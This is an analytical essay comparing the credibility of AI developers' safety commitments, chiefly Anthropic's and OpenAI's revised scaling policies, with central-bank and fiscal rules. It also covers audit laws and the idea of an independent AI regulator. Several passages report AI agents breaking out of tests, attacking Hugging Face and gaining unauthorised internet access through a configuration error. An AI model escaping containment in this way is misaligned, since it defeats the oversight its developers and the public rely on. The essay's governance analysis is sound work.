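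In Gan's scenario, the most advanced model would be 57 times too dangerous without new safety research. Making it safe enough would take at least 17 months with all computing power devoted to that research, and the regulator has 30 months. If the research were half as productive as assumed, it would take at least 34 months, and the regulator would have to break one of its promises even if everyone had acted in good faith.

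Karnofsky's case for flexibility rests largely on this kind of uncertainty. He writes that binding commitments have proved harder to get right than he expected. If a required protection is burdensome and achieves little, staff may follow the rule's wording but neglect its purpose, and people may turn against safety policies in general. A critic in the comments replied that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change its promise at any time. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is more likely to release models with unacceptable risks without the promise, but on balance they would rather the company change it honestly than leave in place a promise it wouldn't keep.

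As with oil shocks and inflation targets, flexibility helps only if outsiders can check the reason for using it.

### What a central bank has that a developer lacks

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) mentions economic policy, along with treaties and contracts, as an area where credible promises help. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model* draws on how stock exchanges regulate themselves. Neither is about central banks, so the comparison below is an inference from the two literatures.

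A central bank's promise refers to a price index that a statistics office usually publishes on a fixed schedule. AI developers have no comparable measure. The ideal test of whether a model helps amateurs make weapons would have one group try to make a weapon with the model's help and another group try without it. Nobody can run that experiment safely, so developers mostly use easier tests, such as questions about biology. A low score is reassuring, though the model might do better with different instructions or extra tools. A high score is much weaker evidence, because answering questions is easier than making a weapon. Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that this risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large controlled trial, Karnofsky wrote that there was still no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

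Central banks also set interest rates several times a year, so the public has many chances to see whether they keep their word. An AI limit may bind only once or twice. The reputation formula from Barro and Gordon's model shows why this matters. Suppose a policymaker gives the next period a weight of 0.9, but there may not be another period in which the promise matters. Multiplying 0.9 by the chance that there will be gives the effective weight:

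| Chance of another period | Effective weight | Share of the inflation bias that reputation can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 0.90 | 95% |
| 1 in 2 | 0.45 | 62% |
| 1 in 5 | 0.18 | 31% |

These percentages apply to inflation, but the same reasoning applies to an AI developer. If it thinks the next system could give it a decisive lead, it has little reason to protect its reputation. Its good behaviour in the early rounds may also reveal little about how it will behave later. Gan assumes that three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months of an eighteen-month period of rapid progress, so a developer could keep every early promise before facing the one that matters most.

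Mistakes in monetary policy are usually reversible. The Federal Reserve reacted late to the inflation of 2021 and 2022, and inflation still fell without mass unemployment. The catastrophe Gan considers is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Less extreme mistakes can be permanent too, since a developer can't recall a model's weights after publishing them. When harm is irreversible, a limit is more valuable but reputation is less useful, because distrust after a catastrophe comes too late to prevent it. An unnecessary pause is easier to reverse, unless a rival uses it to take the lead.

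Finally, a central bank has sole control of its currency. When New Zealand's bank tightened policy in 1994, no competitor could issue cheaper New Zealand dollars. There are already several AI developers, and Karnofsky expects more as any given capability becomes cheaper to build. In the model used by Han and colleagues, two developers will choose safety without any agreement if the risk of disaster is high enough, but the range of risks for which this is true disappears as the number of developers grows.

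### How could an outsider tell learning from rationalisation?

A developer that loosens its limit will usually say that it has learned something. Outsiders can start by asking whether it already knew this when it made the promise. Anthropic's old policy implied that it would eventually have to protect its weights from state-backed thieves. Karnofsky now says there is no plausible way to do so in time without something close to a pause. But he also writes that when he first promoted such policies, he already thought this level of security would be out of reach if powerful AI arrived soon. He says he learned that people would treat the policy as a rigid promise and that the thresholds would put pressure on the company's assessments, and these are better candidates for real learning than the difficulty of securing the weights.

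A change of mind just before a limit becomes burdensome is also more suspicious than an early one. Karnofsky began arguing for the revision a year before Anthropic adopted it, which counts in his favour. But the company's leaders already saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years, so they could foresee the burden.

The direction of successive revisions is also informative, because a developer that is learning should sometimes find that a limit was too loose. If tightening and loosening were equally likely each time, five loosenings in a row would happen by chance about 3 per cent of the time. A developer might have deliberately made its first limit strict, which would make loosening more likely, but it could have said so when it announced the limit.

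In 2024 Karnofsky suggested judging companies by how often they revise their policies and whether they list open questions and eventually resolve them. Counting revisions doesn't distinguish learning from rationalisation, because both produce revisions. A list of questions is more useful if the developer also says in advance how each answer would change the limit. For example, before a trial it could promise to loosen the limit if amateurs with the model do no better than those with a search engine, and to tighten it if they succeed twice as often. If the developer then loosened the limit despite the second result, outsiders would have good reason to suspect rationalisation.

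## What has happened to AI limits when they began to bind?

Anthropic's promise to pause is a good case for these tests because the company publishes a changelog of its revisions. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, issued in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required protections (Anthropic, 2023). The company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build stronger models outpaced its ability to meet the safety requirements for them.

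Anthropic expected the requirements for the next level to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might matter within a year or two, and it promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement on the British government's AI safety proposals, calls the pause promise perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

The first version of Anthropic's policy had an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The company would loosen its limits only after consulting governments, and would explain its reasons publicly as far as possible. Like a war under the gold standard, such an emergency would be rare and hard to fake. Ordinary competition didn't count, and in a footnote Anthropic ruled out using other companies' dangerous models as an excuse for its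 own, to avoid a "race to the bottom".

### From emergencies to ordinary competition

By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) included a possible exception for competition. The company still had to pause training if it couldn't secure a model properly. But it might lower its requirements if a rival had reached the same threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to admit how dangerous AI systems, including its own, had become, and press the American government to act.

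Version 3.0, in February 2026, removed the general duty to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version dated 8 July, commits the company to delay in only two situations:

| | September 2023 | May 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's protections aren't ready** | Pause training or delay release | Pause training, unless temporary measures are equally safe | Delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its close rivals can show that they have contained the risk |
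| **A close rival is less careful** | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency | Anthropic may lower its requirements | No duty to delay |

Both situations in the last column apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI's contribution to research seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has a clear lead, its duty to delay ends once it no longer believes the lead is significant.

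The exception in the 2025 policy also required that the rival had already crossed the threshold or was about to. Anthropic may now cross it first, as long as a less careful rival is close behind.

Some promises remain unconditional, such as Anthropic's promise to maintain or improve its current protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do. In April 2026 it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the policy doesn't cover. This indicates its intentions but isn't a limit, because the company could consider a pause and reject it without breaking its word.

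Anthropic replaced the old duty mainly with a published list of safety goals, on which it will grade itself, and with reports every three to six months on its models' risks. Europe's finance ministers made a similar exchange for France and Germany in 2003, but they broke their own procedure to do it. Anthropic followed its announced procedure when its board approved the change and the company published the new text.

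Anthropic's chief executive and one other senior official now decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. If their case depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management. This makes the argument from competition harder to use casually, but the board and the Trust are still Anthropic's own governing bodies.

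### Anthropic's reasons

A developer may abandon a limit because it has already gained the benefits, because financial incentives have changed its judgement, because rivals haven't stopped, or because the limit was wrong. Anthropic (2026) relied mainly on the argument that rivals hadn't stopped, and partly on the argument that the limit was wrong.

Anthropic argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". But Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, when it refused to accept their conduct as an excuse. It claims to have learned since then that governments wouldn't step in. It had hoped that by the time its models reached the higher levels, governments would see the danger and help impose protections on everyone. Some of those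 protections may be impossible for one company alone. Anthropic cites the research institute RAND, which found that security against the most capable state-backed thieves is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic also found its thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected. Quick tests couldn't settle how dangerous its models were in biology, and longer studies didn't help much, partly because more powerful models were available by the time they finished. This looks more like real learning than the point about rivals does, because nobody could have known in 2023 how the tests would turn out.

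The company also considered defining the protections for higher levels so loosely that it could easily meet them. It rejected this because it would have kept the policy's wording but defeated its purpose. That choice counts in its favour, because readers of the new policy can see that the duty is gone, and loose definitions would have hidden this.

Anthropic also said that the situation it feared, in which it paused and its rivals didn't, had not yet arisen. This means it rewrote the promise before reaching the point at which the old policy would have forced a long pause.

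### The first time the policy did bind

The old policy did impose some costs. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced the stronger protections for its third safety level, including software that screens users' requests and the model's answers for help with weapons. The company says the cost was reasonable. It kept this limit, although it had made two changes shortly beforehand.

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the dangerous capabilities for its fourth safety level, and the tests for them, before it trained any model at the third. It withdrew that promise in March 2025 as an unnecessary complication, though the same revision did define a higher threshold for weapons. On 14 May it narrowed the third level's security standard, which no longer required protection against model theft by employees with privileged access. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model this way and that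 they made little difference to the risks in question. This may be right, but Anthropic made the change in the same month that it introduced the third level's protections, so it might have done so because it had learned something or because it was running out of time.

The revisions since February 2026 are less one-sided. In April Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. In July it stopped promising to show every employee the complete reports, but promised to disclose when it had removed material from the public versions. Revisions in both directions are better evidence of learning than a series of loosenings would be, though none has restored the duty to pause.

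One of the July changes reinterpreted the trigger for the remaining duties to delay. Anthropic decided that if AI tools make research much faster but other obstacles grow and keep overall progress at its usual pace, this does not count as a dramatic acceleration, because progress might continue at that pace. This is a sensible reading of a threshold meant to detect runaway progress. It also means that Anthropic's models could become enormously important to its research without triggering a duty to delay, unless they could replace its whole research staff.

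### What the critics answered

Most of the critics the blogger thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* didn't want Anthropic to keep its old promise whatever the consequences. He credits the company with admitting the change in advance, which he thinks is better than quietly breaking the promise later. But he argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for developers and governments to trust each other.

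Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, takes a similar view. He thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic should never have published it, so the company was right to drop it but should still answer for having made the promise. He says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, which partly answers Karnofsky's complaint about a lack of specifics. Most of these conversations were private, so outsiders have only Habryka's account, but one exchange was public. When a critic wrote that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior employee, replied that the conditions were very clear and quoted the pledge. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy stated the conditions clearly, not that they would never change.

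If people did rely on the promise, Anthropic received some of its benefits before dropping it. The company says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its own. Williams and Freund say that such policies became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and Europe. These benefits remained after Anthropic withdrew the promise. Time inconsistency would produce this pattern, but so would a sincere change of mind. A developer is unlikely to announce that it has already got what it wanted from a promise, or that money has affected its judgement, so the absence of those reasons from Anthropic's account is weak evidence against them.

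Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, says he never believed the policy. The change didn't surprise him, just as inflation doesn't surprise the public in Barro and Gordon's model, because they expect it. Habryka had also set up a prediction market on whether Anthropic's commitments would ever force it to pause. By April 2026, the estimated chance was close to zero.

Thezvi expects Anthropic to use less careful companies' conduct as an excuse for going ahead with almost anything. He has promised to publicly admit he was wrong if the company ever pauses for a long time at significant cost to itself.

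### OpenAI's two promises about rivals

OpenAI added an exception for competition to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

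Fortune (2025) reports that critics singled out this clause and also objected that OpenAI would no longer have to test its models for their ability to spread disinformation. The clause seems to invite each developer to loosen its limits because another has done so. But the last condition would slow such a race if everyone adopted it. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 10 on some invented scale and a rival's rate 3. OpenAI could lower its safeguards to just above 3. The rival couldn't then cite OpenAI's change to justify loosening its own safeguards, because they would already be weaker than OpenAI's.

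The weak point is that OpenAI decides whether a rival's safeguards are comparable. OpenAI has never announced an adjustment under this exception, which requires an announcement, so it has probably never used it.

The other, much older promise is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of the race to AGI would leave no time for safety, so it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. The Charter suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

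In principle, the OpenAI Charter's clause on joining a leading project deals with the problem of rivals who won't stop, because a company that joins the leader is no longer racing against it. But the Charter names nobody outside OpenAI to judge whether another project is safe enough or close enough to building AGI, and it leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. To invoke the clause, OpenAI would have to conclude that a competitor was both ahead of it and trustworthy, which its managers, staff and investors would all have reasons to deny. Anthropic's new duty to match careful competitors has the same difficulty, though it requires much less. There is no public record of OpenAI invoking the clause, so it too has never been tested.

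### A threshold that OpenAI said it had crossed

The highest level of OpenAI's framework, Critical, began to bind in 2026. According to The Decoder, a system at the level below, High, needs safeguards before release, while a Critical system needs them during development. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, but management decides. When the framework appeared, a critic complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the company hadn't yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. The rule therefore specified when OpenAI had to act but left much of the response to be worked out later.

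OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra but made the public version refuse advanced requests of this kind.

On this evidence, OpenAI kept its limit. It could have decided that Astra fell just short of the threshold, as Karnofsky felt pressure to do with Anthropic's models. OpenAI may have been candid because it could still sell the model, whereas Anthropic's higher thresholds would have required Anthropic to stop. The contrast somewhat supports Karnofsky's argument that companies assess their models more honestly when the result doesn't automatically hurt them. This is only one case, though, and Astra's abilities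 may have been too obvious to deny.

OpenAI is also changing the framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company began the rewrite in August, as Astra approached the threshold. The timing invites suspicion that OpenAI wants to loosen the limit, but the company was also adding safeguards at the time, including monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20 per cent. It doesn't seem to have published a new version by early December, so outsiders can't yet tell whether the rewrite loosens the limit.

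### The postponed duties in Europe's AI Act

Legislators can also loosen a limit just before it starts to bind. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved most of these duties to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems built into products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028, a year longer than under the original Act.

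When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it argued that companies couldn't fairly be expected to comply while the necessary technical standards were unfinished, which implies that the original date was wrong. It also wanted to reduce costs for European businesses, partly because of competition with other countries.

This limit is suspended until a fixed date, whereas the EU set no return date when it suspended its budget rules in 2020. But legislators can move the date again or drop the limit later, as the US Congress did with Gramm-Rudman-Hollings. The comparison with Anthropic's promise is loose, because the postponed duties concern how people use AI systems rather than whether a developer may train a more powerful one.

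### Restraint without a rule

In 2026 developers also held back several times when no published rule clearly required it. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. Anthropic made a similar but smaller decision that summer, after some of its models reached outside systems during tests.

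| What the developer did | Did an earlier rule require it? | Has it ended? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some training of its latest models in August | Possibly in part | Yes, after two weeks, though its largest planned training run waited until 28 August |
| Anthropic paused its riskier training environments in the summer | No published rule did | Yes, after several weeks |
| OpenAI restricted Astra's cyber features in September | Yes, though the rule left the details open | No, but vetted customers are getting more access |
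| OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 20 September | No published rule did | Yes, on 1 October |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Only internal standards that it had tightened since July | Not by 18 November |

The first entry is uncertain because the August pause may have had more than one cause. OpenAI presented it as a response to the incident. But OpenAI had also said that Astra might reach the Critical level, and the framework requires safeguards for such a model during development. If those safeguards weren't ready, OpenAI had a reason under the framework to stop even without the incident.

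Access to the restricted cyber features is already widening. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November OpenAI released a specialised model to a small group of vetted customers for finding and repairing security flaws. It planned to offer the model to all approved customers of its security programme within weeks. This looks like a rule working as intended, since the framework calls for safeguards and doesn't forbid all use.

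The September pause was purely a management decision. A research model had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training, used its own AI agents to look for other ways out, and repaired the flaws they found. This took 11 days, according to the company's account in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI chose the conditions for restarting and decided for itself that it had met them. It announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Two outside groups that had found weaknesses in its systems earlier in the year said they hadn't verified the repairs.

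OpenAI stopped valuable work twice in two months and withheld a finished product, which is evidence against the view that AI developers will never give up anything for safety. Alan Blinder made a similar point about the central bankers of the 1980s. But OpenAI had just been involved in a widely reported attack, so carrying on as before would have damaged its reputation and perhaps brought new laws. We can't tell from its conduct how much of its restraint came from concern about the risks rather than about these consequences.

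The pauses were also short. OpenAI's two pauses would have delayed it by 25 days, about 7 per cent of a year, even if both had stopped all its training, which they didn't. Karnofsky thought that Anthropic's old policy might have required a pause of years. A company can accept a two-week delay without losing its place in a race, so we can learn little from these decisions about whether it would accept a delay that let a rival overtake it.

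Discretion had one clear advantage in 2026, which was that it let managers respond to a problem their written thresholds described badly. The limits in both companies' policies depend mostly on what a model can do, whereas the pauses followed failures to contain what models did. Responding to these incidents wasn't time inconsistency, because they gave managers new information. But managers responded only after something had gone wrong, which would be too late if the damage were irreversible.

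OpenAI has since made part of its response standing practice. It says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and requires a safety review before employees can use a research model, and again before public release. It acknowledges that its new requirements slow its releases. OpenAI can still change these rules at any time, and it has had them for only a few months, most of that time while the July attack was fresh in memory.

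## Which features of lasting rules could AI limits copy?

OpenAI can drop its new safety practices whenever it likes. The monetary and fiscal record suggests five features that might make an AI limit harder to abandon, though none guarantees that a rule will last. They are a judge separate from the developer, a narrow exception, a duty to explain departures, a requirement to make up for overruns, and an early start.

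Legislators and developers have copied parts of most of these features, but of the arrangements below, only California's SB 53 was a law in force in early December 2026. It took effect on 1 January 2026, as Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) explains. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. It takes effect in January 2027, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) notes that its audits start a year later.

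| Arrangement | What it is | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Law on published safety frameworks | In force |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Law on safety frameworks and yearly audits | Takes effect in January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| AB 1405 (California) | Law on who may audit AI systems | Passed, with compulsory registration from January 2029 |
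| Embedded evaluators | Promises by Anthropic and OpenAI | OpenAI has signed up four evaluators for a first phase, and Anthropic has named one |
| White House accord | Voluntary promises by six companies | Signed in September, with first deadlines on 31 December |

These mostly govern how developers write, follow and check their own limits. None of them sets a capability at which a developer must stop training.

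### A separate judge

The best argument for a separate judge is that Germany's Constitutional Court stopped the government in 2023 from using leftover pandemic borrowing for climate projects. But Switzerland's debt brake has outlasted Germany's original limit even though Swiss courts can't strike down a federal budget, which is the best argument that a separate judge isn't needed. A judge can stop a government from quietly getting around a rule, but can't stop it from openly changing the rule.

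Embedded evaluators are the closest thing AI developers have to a separate judge. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outsiders work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for access, reporting and funding aren't settled, and is discussing pilots with non-profit groups that would use their own money.

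OpenAI's evaluators are more independent, but they have less access than it promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether its models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks these terms fall short of employee-level access.

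Evaluators also depend on employees who feel free to talk to them. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information, but two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Even with full cooperation, evaluators report what they find, and the company still decides whether to train or release a model.

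Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the auditor's pay depend on the audit's result. The auditor may see unredacted documents and must describe and explain any material departure from the law's requirements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

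But the audit checks whether a developer has followed its own safety framework, not whether the framework is any good, so a developer that promises very little could pass easily. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* calls this scope "relatively modest" and defends it by arguing that experts still disagree about how to measure safety.

California's AB 1405 will require auditors to register with the state and bar them from assessing their own work, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They also can't assign anyone to an audit who had a major role in the matter at the developer in the previous 12 months. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for a year after the audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could still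 hope for one afterwards.

Neither AB 1405 nor SB 53 requires anyone to have an audit. A companion law, SB 813, sets up independent organisations to assess AI systems, but in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes that scheme as voluntary too.

### An exception that costs something and ends

The gold standard's exception for war worked because everyone could see whether there was a war, and people expected governments to return to gold afterwards. But governments can stretch even a carefully written exception. Under Germany's debt brake, the government declared an emergency retroactively in 2023 and has postponed repayment to 2033.

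OpenAI's exception for when a rival releases a system with weaker safeguards is the nearest equivalent to a fiscal rule's escape clause. The release is an outside event, but OpenAI itself judges the rival's safeguards. The main deterrent to using the exception is that OpenAI must announce it, and the exception has no end date.

Courts might also deter developers from abandoning a limit. Wildeford points out that judges deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do. If most developers kept a limit, one that abandoned it and caused harm would find it harder to argue that it had taken reasonable care. But a negligence claim can succeed only after someone has been harmed, and the deterrent would disappear if most developers abandoned the limit together.

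### Explaining each departure

When New Zealand's government loosened its inflation target in 1996, it had to do so publicly, and it made only a small change. Publicity was a much weaker restraint in the United States, where Congress openly classified the 2000 census as an emergency to get around its spending limits.

Publicity is required by law under California's SB 53. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies most strictly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. If they make a "material modification" to the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law doesn't define "material modification".

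A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can sue to collect it. Even for the smallest company in this group, $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. Illinois will allow penalties of up to $3 million for later violations.

Under SB 53, a developer can avoid the penalty for breaking its framework by rewriting the framework first. It could delete a limit, resume training the next day and explain the change four weeks later. The attorney general could sue if the explanation were materially false or misleading, but not because the reasons were weak. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and published its reasons.

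The law therefore encourages developers to change their promises openly instead of quietly breaking them. It also gives them a reason to promise less, since the penalty applies only to promises they have made. A stronger law could make developers publish their reasons and then wait before loosening a limit, much as Kydland and Prescott suggested a two-year delay for new economic rules. Rewriting a limit would then not help a developer respond to immediate pressure from a rival.

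### Making up for overruns

Switzerland's debt brake records each overrun in an account, and the government has to make up for it later. Inflation targets have lasted without a similar requirement. After 2021 the main central banks tried to bring inflation back to 2 per cent, but they didn't try to reverse the extra price rises. Reversing them would have required falling prices and probably a deep recession.

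No AI arrangement makes a developer make up for exceeding a limit. The White House accord comes closest, because it calls for companies to fix the problems they find. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a one-page document that six companies signed voluntarily on 29 September. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company should have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to ensure problems are fixed.

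The accord doesn't create a common auditor or specify how to test models, so each company could hire a different auditor to apply a different test. Its details are still being worked out. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They only "aim" to hold the first meetings of their board committees by that January deadline.

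A developer that fixes a fault still keeps any lead it gained by going ahead too soon. To remove that lead, a developer could have to delay its next model by three months if it trained the current one for three months before its protections were ready. This would work only if the first model had done no irreversible harm, and the developer would find the delay hardest to accept when a rival was close behind.

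### Starting before the limit hurts

Adopting a rule before it becomes hard to keep may do more to get it passed than to make it last. New Zealand's two main parties both backed the 0 to 2 per cent inflation target before the 1990 election, about four years before the ceiling became hard to keep to, and later versions of the target have lasted. But Germany's debt brake gave way after an easy first decade, while Switzerland's survived even though it required budget savings in its first year.

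The AI laws have delayed start dates. NYU Stern's centre argues that the gap before 2028 gives developers, regulators and auditors time to prepare. California's legislators planned to start registering auditors in 2027 but moved the date to 2029 before passing AB 1405. Opponents can also use a delay to weaken a law before it takes effect.

Congress could override the state laws before the first Illinois audit. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years. In return, large developers would have needed an audit every six months and faced penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The auditing duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress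 renewed them.

Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. In November Trahan proposed letting states keep any law that protects people better than the federal one. No federal statute had overridden the state laws by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

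### A central bank for AI?

An independent AI regulator modelled on a central bank could provide several of these features together. It could judge developers' models, decide when an exception applied and publish its reasons. Like a central bank, it would need a narrow task and a way for the public to tell whether it was succeeding.

A legislature could give an AI regulator the fairly narrow task of deciding only whether a model has a stated capability and whether its protections meet a stated standard. If it told the regulator to make AI "safe and beneficial" instead, unelected officials would end up making political choices about jobs, privacy and defence. California and Illinois already define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single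 incident of certain kinds.

Judging the regulator would be harder. Suppose its goal is to keep the chance of such an incident below 1 per cent a year, but it carelessly lets the chance rise to 10 per cent. It would still have about a 59 per cent chance of a clean record after five years. A central bank that made a comparable mistake would see inflation rise, usually within a year or two. The public would have to judge an AI regulator mostly by its tests and its reasoning, which are much harder to follow than a price index.

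In New Zealand, ministers agree a target and the central bank chooses how to meet it, which is a good model for democratic control. For AI, legislators could define which capabilities are dangerous and how much risk is acceptable, and the regulator would apply those standards to individual models. The government could overrule the regulator only by publishing an order that expired after a fixed time. A change in interest rates affects everyone, but a decision to stop training would fall on one company, so that company should have a right to appeal to a court.

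Industry influence would probably be a greater danger for an AI regulator than for central banks. Posen argued that central banks rely on support from the financial sector, which generally wants low inflation. The most powerful AI companies would often want looser limits. The regulator would need access to their models, and many of its best-qualified recruits would have worked for them or hope to later. Outside evaluators already face this imbalance of power, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). A fund that all developers pay into would stop each company from choosing and paying its own examiner. Large developers might also support expensive rules because smaller rivals couldn't afford to comply.

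Under the US Supreme Court's *Slaughter* ruling, a president could probably dismiss the heads of a new federal AI regulator at will, because a new body wouldn't share the history that protects the Federal Reserve. Kathryn Judge, a law professor at Columbia University, told AP that the Fed's own independence is weaker now that it is the only such body left. The June draft bill gave oversight to an office in the Commerce Department rather than creating an independent regulator.

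Congress could write a fixed limit into law and leave less to the regulator, but someone would still have to measure the models. Congress can't give that job to an official it controls, because the Supreme Court rejected a similar arrangement for automatic budget cuts in 1986. States have more freedom, since *Slaughter* concerns the president's powers, not governors'. But a state regulator would last only as long as Congress allowed it, and it couldn't control developers that do no business in the state.

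### One limit, written twice

Suppose a developer tests its models on 100 simulated computer networks. It promises to stop training any model that can break into at least 50 of them by itself, and to resume only when the developer can contain the model securely. All the figures here are invented.

| | Bare promise | Promise with the five features |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge** | The developer | An outside evaluator, chosen by a public body and paid from a common fund |
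| **Exception** | None stated | 90 days of further training if the evaluator confirms that a rival's model scores at least 50, at a charge of $10 million a day |
| **Departures** | No duty to explain | Published reasons before training resumes, and a year's wait before any permanent loosening |
| **Overruns** | Nothing to make up | One day's delay to the next model for each extra day of training |
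| **Start** | When the best models score 45 | When the best models score 10 |

Suppose the developer's newest model scores 52, the developer can't yet contain it securely, and a rival releases a model that scores 60. Under the bare promise, managers can announce that the limit made sense only if everyone kept it, and carry on. They may be right, but no outsider has checked the rival's model or the developer's reasoning.

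Under the second version, the evaluator tests the rival's model, which it can do because the rival has released it. The exception then applies, and the developer trains for another 90 days, pays $900 million and must delay its next model by 90 days. If the rival has also stopped by then, the arrangement has worked, because the developer has caught up and the limit applies again.

If the rival is still training when the 90 days end, the developer must stop just as the race gets closer. A developer that expects to lose $5 billion by stopping will press the public body for another 90 days, and then perhaps for more, until the exception has replaced the limit. European governments repeatedly extended their budget exceptions under less pressure. Raising the charge above $5 billion would discourage renewals, but it would also discourage the first use, which the exception was meant to allow. If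 the rival trained in secret, however, the evaluator would have nothing to test and the developer could never use the exception.

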